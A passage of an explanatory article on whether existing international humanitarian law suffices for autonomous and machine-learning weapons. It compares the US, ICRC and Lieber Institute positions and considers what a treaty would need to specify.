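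The United States, which also opposes a fixed standard of human control, argues that existing law is enough. According to the Lieber Institute, the US often cites 11 guiding principles that it helped draft and that the GGE adopted by 2019. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for complying with it. On this view, a commander who has no basis for estimating what the classifier drone will do among tractors must keep it on the ground, whether or not the law defines learned behavior.

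The ICRC agrees with much of this. It calls the existing rules technology neutral, says they already prohibit some autonomous weapons, and expects a rigorous legal review to lead to many of the limits it proposes. But it points out that governments disagree about which limits the law requires. For example, the ICRC thinks some weapons based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful everywhere. A government could approve such a drone after 300 successful flights, and both it and the ICRC would say they were applying the existing rule.

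The ICRC also argues in its June 2026 paper that new rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns. At the November conference, most participating governments maintained that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind, Jurist reports. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already deploying the technology, according to Løvold.

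The ICRC, like China in 2022, cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for an early ban. The comparison is weak for autonomous weapons as a whole, which the ICRC calls "already a reality", but stronger for weapons that keep learning in flight, since there is little public evidence that anyone has used them.

Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani take a middle position in their Lieber Institute article. They accept that the American approach may offer real flexibility, but argue that it needs stronger safeguards, such as minimum procedures for reviews, more explainable systems and stricter control over high-risk functions. The United States could adopt all of these in its own directive, without a treaty.

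A treaty would settle the disagreement about trained weapons only if its rules were more specific than the existing ones. Governments have long argued about what makes a weapon indiscriminate, and they could argue for just as long about whether people "sufficiently" understand a drone. A rule restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would leave less room for argument, because a developer could tell from it that "tank" may stay on the list of target labels and "truck" may not.
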